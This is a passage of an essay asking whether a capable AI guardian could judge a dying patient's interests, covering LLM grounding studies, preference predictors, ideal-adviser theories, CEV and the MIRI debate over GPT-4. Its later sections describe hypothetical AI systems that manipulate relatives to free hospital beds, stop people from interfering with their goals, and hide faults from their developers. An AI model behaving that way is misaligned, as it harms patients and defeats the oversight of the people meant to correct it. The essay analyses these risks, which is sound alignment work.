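GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to sight in human ratings. The strength of that relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images therefore probably helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not published, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

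Further training on human ratings tests more directly whether the models lacked data. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then measured how closely the model matched people on which words are experienced in similar ways. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, its correlation with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved its movement ratings for English words, from 0.105 to 0.345, so the model had learned more than a list of scores. Training it to answer questions about the senses improved its ratings much less.

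Much of the gap that Xu and colleagues found may therefore come from missing data. A model without legs can still learn to predict how strongly people associate a word with their legs if it is trained on enough of their ratings. Exposure to images is evidently not enough by itself, because GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's before the extra training.

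Smell provides similar evidence. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,010 questions, such as which of two molecules smells stronger. The best model got 64.4% right, compared with roughly a third for guessing. Models did about seven points better on average when the question named a compound than when it gave the chemical structure, which suggests that they relied on what people had written about the substance. Makri and colleagues also cite specialised neural networks that have no sense of smell but, given the right data, predict smells from molecular structure as well as people can describe them.

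Models do worse on sensations that people rarely describe. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, showed 347 images to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared their responses with those of more than 500 people. The models linked beauty with joy and admiration, as people did. But people reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen for images they found beautiful, whereas the models mostly linked beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Abe and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too little about such sensations, or that training models to be helpful and harmless may have had side effects.

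A model may also know about a feeling and fail to mention it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". It sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less often. The correlation between how often models and people gave each type of answer for each word was at most 0.38, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97.

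The same models did much better when the researchers named a feature, such as emotion, and asked them to rate words on it. The best model reached 0.76 on this task, against an estimated human limit of 0.87, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Size did not help when the models had to come up with their own answers. Reframing the question or asking for more answers did not close the gap with people. Models without post-training gave answers somewhat closer to people's, so training models to be good assistants may cause part of the problem.

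For a guardian, this is a failure of attention rather than knowledge. The guardian may give an excellent answer when someone asks whether dialysis is exhausting. But when it has to list what matters to the driver without prompting, it may mention survival rates and clinic schedules and leave out the exhaustion. A more capable guardian may still make this mistake, though a doctor or a checklist could correct it.

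### Forgetting what pain is like

People also fail to use what they know about feelings, including their own. The economist George Loewenstein described a *hot-cold empathy gap*. People who are calm, fed and free of pain (a "cold" state) underestimate how much a "hot" state, such as pain, hunger or fear, would change what they want. People in a hot state underestimate how much their present wishes depend on that state.

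In 2011 Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people to judge the use of cold as an interrogation technique. Participants who had an arm in iced water while they answered thought the technique more painful and less acceptable than those whose arm was in room-temperature water. A third group, who had taken their arm out of iced water ten minutes before answering, judged the technique much as people who had never felt the cold water did.

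Those participants had all had the experience, so lacking it cannot explain their error. In a small 1984 study of childbirth, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that women asked a month before labour generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. Many changed their minds during active labour, and their preferences had shifted back by a month after the birth. Loewenstein noted that this happened even among women who had given birth before.

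An AI could avoid one source of this error because it does not have to set aside its own hunger or pain when it judges someone else's. It could compare what thousands of patients said during a painful treatment with what they said before and after. But people in severe pain seldom write, so most descriptions of pain come from people who are no longer feeling it. Without records made during the pain, a model may learn to underestimate it as its sources do.

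Even if an AI could accurately predict how a person's preferences would change, it would still need a normative assumption to decide which ones to trust. For example, a woman in labour knows how much it hurts at that moment, but before and after labour she may see more clearly how much she cares about an unmedicated birth.

### Healthy people's ratings of illness

People often expect life with an illness or disability to be worse than those living it say it is. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public rated life on dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (being dead) to 1 (full health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious, lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

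Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) tested whether this gap reflects a real difference in how people feel. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people reported their moods whenever a handheld computer prompted them. The patients' moods were not significantly worse. Healthy participants asked to predict a dialysis patient's moods expected much more misery. However, such a study misses patients who had stopped treatment or were too ill to take part, so dialysis is probably harder on the average patient than these results suggest.

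Part of the error comes from failing to consider that people adapt. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson found that healthy people gave higher estimates of quality of life with paraplegia after thinking about how their own feelings about past events had changed over time. The exercise prompted them to consider adaptation but gave them no new information about paraplegia. A capable AI with access to patients' reports should be able to avoid this mistake.

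People who have lived through a condition can still judge it differently from people who have it now. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients, who were judging the condition after it had ended, rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did.

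Patients' own ratings may seem the obvious ones to use, since patients know the condition better. How much weight they deserve depends on why the ratings differ:

- **Better information.** Patients may know that they still see friends and enjoy meals, while healthy people think only about the machine. In that case patients' ratings are more accurate.
- **A different use of the scale.** A person who has spent months in hospital may call a day "good" that they would once have called poor. The two groups might then feel much the same about the condition and describe it in different numbers.
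- **Changed values.** Someone who can no longer sail may come to care less about sailing. Their new rating is sincere, but so was the old one.

Greater capability would help with the first two explanations. A system with enough data on people's moods, behaviour and use of the scale could estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. It could not settle the third in the same way, because the person has changed rather than discovered a mistake. Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting hardship may stop wanting what they cannot have, in which case their contentment would hide a loss. But discounting disabled people's views on these grounds would let others overrule them about their own lives.

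Health services have to choose whose ratings to use. In England, the body that assesses treatments normally uses the public's ratings to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. A low rating for a disability makes curing it look more valuable and saving the life of someone who will remain disabled look less valuable. Using disabled people's own higher ratings reverses both effects. Knowing exactly how each group feels would not remove this trade-off.

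Serious illness may also change how people weigh time against suffering. In 1990 Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. About 10% of healthy people said they would, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The patients may have known that treatment was more bearable than healthy people feared, or three months may have mattered more to them once death was close. The driver refused dialysis two years before his kidneys failed completely, so his answer may have been more like a healthy person's.

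### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Relatives have often known a patient for decades, which should help them predict the patient's treatment choices. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies, which together covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. One patient, for example, had to imagine being in a coma after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine.

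*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63 to 72%). They were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment if the patient had dementia. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time.

*I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites evidence that talking about the subject once makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but does not significantly improve their predictions. They may therefore come away more confident but no better informed. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates try to follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from surrogates' own attitudes to risk.

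Like most of the patients whose answers they were predicting, the surrogates had not experienced dementia. To predict those answers correctly, they needed to know how each patient imagined dementia, not what it is like. Their errors came mostly from poor information or inattention, and a more capable system could make fewer of them.

### Predicting a patient's wishes by machine

A statistical *patient preference predictor* uses what similar people say they would want to estimate what a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with a formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their age, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what they would choose in imagined medical situations. The Swiss resuscitation models of Starke and colleagues, which take a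 similar approach, were only slightly more accurate than the surrogates in the review, but the studies asked different questions. A better comparison is with the participants' own partners, who were less accurate than the models.

Critics object that such a predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. It might predict a devout widow's preference correctly because most devout widows share it, even if her own reasons were different. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained on the individual's own writings and records.

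Marchegiani's objection that such a model is either unnecessary or unhelpful is weaker if relatives overlook or misread the evidence they have. A message about life support may be one of thousands, and a son who dreads losing his mother may give it too little weight. A model could find the message and show it to him, and he could judge it for himself without trusting the model's prediction. If there is no such message, digital twins' weak performance on questions unrelated to their data suggests that a personalised predictor would do little better than a statistical one.

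*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most of the experienced surrogates interviewed supported using a predictor if it made decisions more accurate. It raises the possibility of a "soft default", in which doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. This could make the decision less of a burden, and a daughter acting as surrogate could still mention information the predictor lacked, such as a conversation at breakfast.

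A more serious problem is that most studies train and test predictors on answers that people gave about imagined illness while they could still make their own decisions. If healthy people expect dialysis to be more miserable than it is, their answers will include that mistake, and a predictor with a perfect score will reproduce it. More computing power would only help a predictor match those answers more closely. A better guardian would also need reports from people living with the condition, and someone would have to decide what to do when those reports conflicted with the patient's earlier wishes.

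Such reports exist for dialysis but are much harder to get for the driver's present condition, because people who can neither speak nor understand speech cannot fill in a questionnaire. Some recover and can describe it later, but their memories may be distorted, as those of the former colostomy patients were. A more capable AI might compare many of these accounts with the expressions, sleep and brain activity that doctors recorded at the time to correct some of the distortions. For patients who never recover enough to describe the condition, the AI would have to assume that they felt much the same as those who did.

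## Whether a fully informed adviser could judge what is good for someone

If the driver refused dialysis because he thought it meant living in a hospital, a guardian that follows his refusal is honouring a choice based on a misunderstanding of the treatment. The guardian could instead try to work out what he would want if he knew what dialysis involves. Some philosophers have gone further and proposed that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of them would want for them.

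*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces how the theory reached this form. The simplest version holds that something is good for a person if they want it, which fails when someone wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. Later versions count only informed desires. In 1979, Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive repeated, vivid reminders of the relevant facts. More demanding versions count only what the person would want if they also had the intelligence to understand those facts and had experienced every life open to them.

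But a fully informed version of someone has different needs from the actual person. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, while their fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants hard mathematical problems, which would do the labourer no good.

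Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what this adviser would want the actual person to want, given that person's circumstances and limits. The driver's adviser would know how he would feel after each session and how his daughter would cope, and would say whether a man in his condition should start.

Shemmer points out that Railton does not say what standards the adviser should use. If the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the driver, we would conclude that he was unkind, not that hard work was good for the driver. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was meant to define what is good for someone.

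### A definition or an estimate

To claim that the adviser's wishes make something good for the driver is to define what is good for him. A weaker claim is that those wishes are evidence of what is good for him, and could be wrong.

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who accepts the definition should want a better-informed adviser. We change a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could not be wrong. Similarly, if people's wishes determine what is good for them, it is unclear why their present wishes need correcting. Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) with the example of an ice-cream tasting. Tasters clean their palates between flavours to find out what each one is really like, and this makes sense even if there is no correct favourite. Information can improve a preference in the same way, by making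 it a preference about the option as it really is.

An AI needs a procedure for working out what is good for someone, as well as a definition of it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces one with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his *volition*. To extrapolate it, an AI would start from a model of Fred's mind and work out what he would choose if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes to be. If Fred planned to murder Steve out of hatred, but believed that hatred never justifies killing and hoped to outgrow his hatred, his volition would not include the murder.

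Yudkowsky's proposal, CEV, does this for humanity as a whole, including how people would influence one another as they developed, and acts where the results agree. He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less reliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
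- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Yudkowsky trusts warnings from people's remote future selves more than recommendations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, though it might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake. He also intends the extrapolation only as a starting point, to find out what system people would want to replace it with. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks the AI should stop rather than guess.

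Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that CEV is too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. It also says an AI pursuing CEV should leave alone whatever people would still disagree about, such as pizza toppings.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson argued that CEV has an advantage over the philosophers' theory because it is a method of estimation, which only has to be good enough, whereas a definition has to give an acceptable answer in every case. But Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a companion theory in which "right" refers to the result of such an extrapolation. On that theory, the AI is estimating what a complete extrapolation would produce. If equally good ways of extrapolating a person give different results, there is no single answer to estimate, even for a more capable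 AI.

### Comparing lives

Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Muehlhauser and Williamson considered whether four of his objections also apply to extrapolating one person's volition. An AI might have to do this before it could combine everyone's volitions.

One objection is that a person has many possible advisers. The driver's outlook at 30 differed from his outlook at 60, and the two men might disagree even if they had the same facts. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a rule for weighing them against each other. The mind after the stroke is another possible starting point. Yudkowsky himself worried that if an AI extrapolated only from the present mind of someone with Alzheimer's disease, the extrapolated mind might not want what the rest of us would call a rescue.

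Sobel also argued that an adviser can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a fair judgement of the next. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery will not experience a banker's life as a person fresh from school would. The adviser's verdict therefore depends on the order in which they live the lives, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. An AI might calculate the verdict for every order and still have no reason to prefer one order over the others.

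To avoid this, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel gives two reasons why this may not work. Remembering the monastery along with a hundred other lives is very different from having lived there and known nothing else, so the adviser may misjudge the lives when comparing them. Recovering so many lives at once might also drive the adviser insane. The theory could require an adviser who stays sane, but anyone who could stay sane might be too unlike the driver to judge what is good for him.

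Finally, an adviser who is used to near-perfect knowledge and ability might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Death is sometimes better for a patient, and the driver's adviser might have good reasons to recommend it, but Sobel worries that the adviser would recommend it because of the contrast with his own life.

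Connie Rosati (1995) objects that becoming fully informed can change the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the objection with a choice between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating one flavour doesn't change the taster's preferences, so the same person can judge both. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of ignoring them is different, because each life develops or stifles the sensitivity needed to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely that no settled personality remained to prefer either. This limits Sobel's later defence of idealisation, because the ice-cream tasters in his example keep the same character from one flavour to the next.

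Rosati also argued that a person might not care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. If the driver has always been proud of needing nobody, he may not recognize himself in an adviser who has learned to enjoy being looked after.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern Branwen makes a related reply to Sobel, whose argument, Branwen says, depends on the premise that the adviser never errs. Without that premise, an adviser could have incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself, as every human judge does. This reply works well if the adviser only estimates what is good for the driver. It doesn't help if the adviser's verdict defines what is good for the driver, because then the verdict couldn't be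 wrong.

### Becoming a parent

Ordinary decisions raise the same problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that both teach people what an experience is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a first child.

Suppose a woman now rates a childless life at 8 out of 10 and parenthood at 5. If she has a child, she will rate parenthood at 9 and a childless life at 4. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. She will be glad of her choice either way, so she can't use her later satisfaction to decide what to do.

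Other parents could tell her what to expect, and an AI that had studied millions of them might forecast her ratings exactly. That would help her greatly if she were only uncertain about how she would feel, but it would not show whether she should decide by the 5 or the 9. Paul suggests that people can choose or decline such an experience according to whether they want to discover who they would become. The woman could reasonably decide this way for herself. A guardian would find it harder, because it would first have to know whether its patient wanted to make that discovery.

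Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that being glad afterwards is weak evidence that a choice was right. A teenager who has a baby may later be glad because she loves that particular child, even if waiting would have been better for her. The contentment of dialysis patients who have adapted to treatment is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In the online discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's argument, Yudkowsky defended the project by comparing it with chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, which gives programmers a precise target to approximate. He thinks building an accurate predictive model of a person is straightforward in the same sense. Such a model would predict that someone will drink a glass of bleach they believe is water. If the AI could separate the person's values from their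 beliefs, it could replace the false belief with its own knowledge and run the model again, and the model would then predict that the person would choose water.

Separating a person's values from their errors works in the glass example because everyone agrees which part of the model is the mistake. In general, the separation requires a normative assumption, because even a perfect record of behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules define winning. Yudkowsky accepted that an accurate model of a person would be very messy, and that getting consistent advice from it would take more than adding knowledge and running it for longer.

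He also questioned whether the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that future craving as a reason to give him heroin now. He can judge the addicted life from outside, by his present values, using an accurate prediction of how strong the craving would be. Branwen describes a similar argument by Anton Tupa, who held in his 2006 dissertation that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

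For heroin and similar cases, this is a good answer to Sobel's claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and it removes the need to erase any memories. It is less convincing for parenthood. A mother's love for her child is also a powerful attachment produced by the experience, and a rule that counted only present values would treat it like an addiction. Yudkowsky's version is more flexible because a person's present values can include a wish for their future self to get what it comes to want. The woman deciding whether to have a child may have such a wish, but she has to decide how far it extends and which changes would be growth and which would be damage. If she has never settled this, an AI could not find the answer even in a perfect model of her present values.

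Yudkowsky replied to the worry that an adviser might prefer the actual person dead by suggesting that this preference may come from a known inconsistency in how people judge gains and losses. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose death counts as 0, the adviser's own life is worth 100, and the driver's life on dialysis would be worth 40. If the adviser imagines falling from 100 to 40, the loss of 60 feels like −120, which seems worse than death. If the adviser instead scores the driver's life as the driver would live it, it is worth 40, which is better than death. An AI would have to remove this inconsistency to get coherent advice, and it could still keep an accurate model of how the driver himself would react. This would remove one source of the bias, although an adviser might still look down on ordinary lives for other reasons.

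To handle disagreement among advisers, Yudkowsky pointed to Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, which Muehlhauser and Williamson had also proposed. An AI would model many versions of a person, each developed from a different starting point, and let them vote and bargain. Each version would live only one life, so none would need to forget anything. Yudkowsky thought there could never be too many versions, and that the only limit would be how many the available computers could model.

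But the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose the driver's informed versions rank three options like this:

| Share of versions | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | No dialysis | One-month trial | Permanent dialysis |
| 40% | Permanent dialysis | One-month trial | No dialysis |
| 15% | One-month trial | Permanent dialysis | No dialysis |

If the option with the most first choices wins, he gets no dialysis. Permanent dialysis wins a run-off between the two leading options by 55% to 45%. If each version gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, the trial wins with 115 points per 100 versions, against 95 for permanent dialysis and 90 for none. Even if the AI knew every ranking, it would still need someone to choose the voting rule. Bargaining can help, because versions that care intensely about one question can trade away influence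 on others, but bargaining also needs rules.

Those rules can be dangerous when a parliament represents many people. In a 2023 note added to Arbital's account of CEV, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in Bostrom's original version, in which members bargain knowing that a randomly chosen member will take control if they fail to agree. Suppose 99% of members would create a world worth +1 to everyone, and 1% would create one worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% everything in return for a promise to do no harm. A different starting point for the bargaining avoids this result, but the AI's designers would have to notice the problem first.

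The adviser has to care about the driver's conscious experiences, such as pain and relief, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good idea how it could do so without having any experiences itself. He compared the task to accurately modelling how things get wet without having any water in the model. If judging experiences well doesn't require phenomenal knowledge, a system without feelings could do it. Otherwise, the adviser would need feelings of its own.

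### When the model could be a person

An adviser with feelings would raise a moral problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, and an AI could create enormous numbers of these simulations to understand people, test how they reacted to different conditions, and delete them when it had learned enough.

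The parliament would involve this risk if its members were detailed enough. Suppose the guardian modelled a thousand versions of the driver, each living through five years of dialysis. If each version experienced the illness it simulated, the guardian would have created 5,000 years of illness to decide on treatment for one man. Ending a simulation might also kill someone. In Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), most civilisations that can simulate whole populations either keep the simulations too simple to be alive or commit to running them for ever.

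Yudkowsky answered that an AI should use abstract models. For example, the digital twins that researchers have tested predict answers to survey questions without reproducing anyone's brain. Abstract models may be enough for many decisions. But if Sobel is right that an adviser has to experience some lives to judge them, an adviser that experienced nothing would be unreliable about those lives. Making the model more lifelike would then improve the advice, but it would also increase the chance that producing the advice harms someone.

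In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested looking for a test that could certify some computations as definitely not people. The test could reject many harmless computations, as long as it never approved one that was a person. An AI would then run only approved models. Nobody has such a test, and designing one would require at least a partial theory of which systems are conscious. A more capable AI might help find that theory, and better reasoning might also let it predict people with simpler models. More computing power alone would make the problem worse, because detailed simulations would be easier to run.

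### Choices that idealisation leaves open

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he had come to doubt that something like the ideal adviser theory, previously his best guess about value, could provide an authoritative standard. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons the actual Carlsmith cannot understand. It says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith could become this being through a process that gave him full information, but he could also become many other things. He asks what would show that this process had improved his values instead of replacing them.

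Becoming fully informed might change someone's values without introducing any falsehood that would count against the process. Carlsmith considers an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though the novel contains no false claims or bad arguments. He thinks the novel would corrupt him, but after reading it he would think he had seen the truth. Full information includes the contents of the novel, but it doesn't show which of these judgments is right.

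The person's own opinion about how to idealise him does not settle the question either. He may have conflicting opinions, or trust a method that he would reject if he understood it better. Asking his idealised self which method to use is circular, much like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by using the best rule. Many bad methods would also produce a person who approves of them. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips. Adding checks does not end the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years reviewing each step, he could still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

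Carlsmith accepts that the different methods might largely agree, or at least agree enough to be useful. Few of his possible idealised selves are likely to want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely treat that as a mistake. Where the methods disagree, he concludes that no hidden fact about himself settles the matter. Even if he knew exactly what each imagined adviser would say, he would still have to decide which ones to trust, and that is partly a decision about who to be.

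A more capable AI could still help a great deal by correcting factual mistakes, finding where a person's possible advisers agree and describing how they came to differ. If it found that almost every informed version of the driver would accept a month of dialysis, that would be strong evidence that he should have it. But if the versions disagreed because some had come to value independence less, the AI would have identified a choice he had never made about how much independence should matter to him.

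Several revised versions of the theory require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests limiting the adviser to what the actual person is capable of knowing, an account he thinks Rosati might accept. The driver's adviser could then learn about home dialysis and talk to patients without living through a hundred unrelated lives. But some mistakes would go uncorrected, because a person may be unable to appreciate something that would be good for them.

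Shemmer adds the condition that the advice must be justifiable, in principle, to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Suppose the adviser has converted to a religion that the facts allow but do not require. The adviser may want the actual person to convert too, but has no argument that person would have reason to accept, so the advice does not count. The condition would also exclude Carlsmith's patterns of light unless somebody he trusted could see the point of them. Shemmer believes that this condition makes the theory coherent, but that it no longer matches what most people mean by well-being.

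More recent work lets people choose which of their possible ideal selves to treat as an authority. Someone who cares about protecting nature, for example, could consider the marine biologist, the climate scientist and the green technology investor she might become, and adopt one of them as her guide. Her choice explains why that adviser's wishes would matter to her. Having her ideal selves vote would also give an answer in many cases, but she might not care about the result. An AI could calculate it for her, which she could not do herself, but that would not make her care. Letting her choose her adviser, however, also allows her to choose badly, which is the problem that led philosophers to imagine better-informed advisers.

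The driver can no longer choose a guide in this way. If his informed selves disagree about dialysis, the guardian or his daughter would have to pick one for him, and they might pick one he never wanted to become.

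## Whether understanding people makes an agent treat them well

Even if the guardian knew what the driver would choose, what he valued, what he meant by a burden and what he would want if he were better informed, it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that intelligence alone would not provide one.

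Bensinger imagined someone who tells a superintelligent machine, "I wish for my values to be fulfilled", and is reduced to a heap of ashes. The machine presumably understood the wish perfectly but had a different goal, since a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate the person who made it.

He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had ridiculed the idea of a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore thought that a machine unable to see that people should have a say in their own happiness would make similar blunders elsewhere, and so could not outwit anyone. That would follow if the machine were mistaken about happiness, but a machine whose programming rewards dopamine makes no mistake by maximising it. It can predict every protest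 and use those predictions to stop people from interfering.

Programmers might instead tell the machine to work out their real values once it is clever enough, and then adopt them. Bensinger replied that they have to write this instruction before the machine is clever, when neither they nor the machine knows exactly what it means. They would need to specify signs of good values for it to look for. If one of those signs is slightly wrong, the mature machine will still follow it, even after it understands what they meant.

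### Why evidence corrects beliefs but not goals

In the standard model, a rational agent chooses the action a with the highest Σ P(o|a) × U(o), where P(o|a) is the probability it gives to outcome o if it takes that action, and U(o) is how much it values that outcome. An agent that expects a treatment to work 90% of the time will revise P when half the patients fail to recover, but no observation contradicts U in this way.

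Suppose a guardian built only to free hospital beds believes that talking about cost persuades 50% of relatives to stop treatment, and that quoting the patient's own words persuades 30%. It then learns that the true figures are 20% and 70%, so it switches to quoting the patient and frees far more beds. Learning how much people care about a parent's wishes has made it more dangerous to the driver.

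Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This is a claim about which minds are possible, so it leaves open how likely a particular training method is to produce one with bad goals.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a model's wrong predictions, because they raise its loss, but can leave bad goals in place. A goal that leads to good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't correct it. His example is evolution, which selected humans strictly for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

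When Yudkowsky made the argument, evolution was the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and one case is weak evidence. Unlike evolution, developers can study a model's behaviour and retrain the model if they dislike it. But they can only correct the faults they notice, and a capable model with the wrong goal may have a reason to hide its faults.

### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023 GPT-4 could give sensible answers to moral questions, and it usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Matthew Barnett argued that researchers at MIRI should conclude from this that aligning AI was easier than they had thought. He accepted that they had never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. His argument was about *value identification*, the problem of producing an explicit function that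 tells good outcomes from bad ones. This requires more than understanding, because an AI could understand values and still lie about them or stay silent. Anyone could ask GPT-4 to judge an outcome and use its answer, and Barnett thought its answers were already nearly as good as an ordinary person's.

MIRI's own writing partly supported him. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the machine throws her out of it. In 2017 MIRI's Nate Soares called the enchanted broom that floods Mickey Mouse's room while filling a cauldron a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. GPT-4 was unlikely to make either mistake. Soares had also written that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

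Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Yudkowsky compared a good model of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would help, but the machine is hard to build for other reasons. Soares pointed out that he had warned in the abstract of his paper on learning values that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

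Another participant noticed that some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "human values". The phrase can mean what people say when asked about their values or a moral problem, or what they would endorse after long reflection, as in CEV. GPT-4 is good evidence that an AI can learn the first. The second might require new moral ideas, much as science requires new theories, and a model could match ordinary moral judgement without being able to produce them. Barnett replied that the first might be enough for an AI with a limited task, such as curing a disease without harming the patients. Yudkowsky himself had recommended building that sort of AI before anything more ambitious.

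They also disagreed about how well such a function would work once a powerful system searched for the outcomes the function rated highest. Soares thought that even ordinary people could not directly say what would be safe to pursue that hard. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly rates one option in 10,000 as excellent, while one in 100,000 really is excellent. Someone who considers ten options has only about a 0.1% chance of encountering an error. A planner that searches a million will find about 100 options that only look excellent and ten that are. If it picks one of these at random, it will choose badly ten times out of 11. Searching more options would not improve those odds, but using a more accurate judge would.

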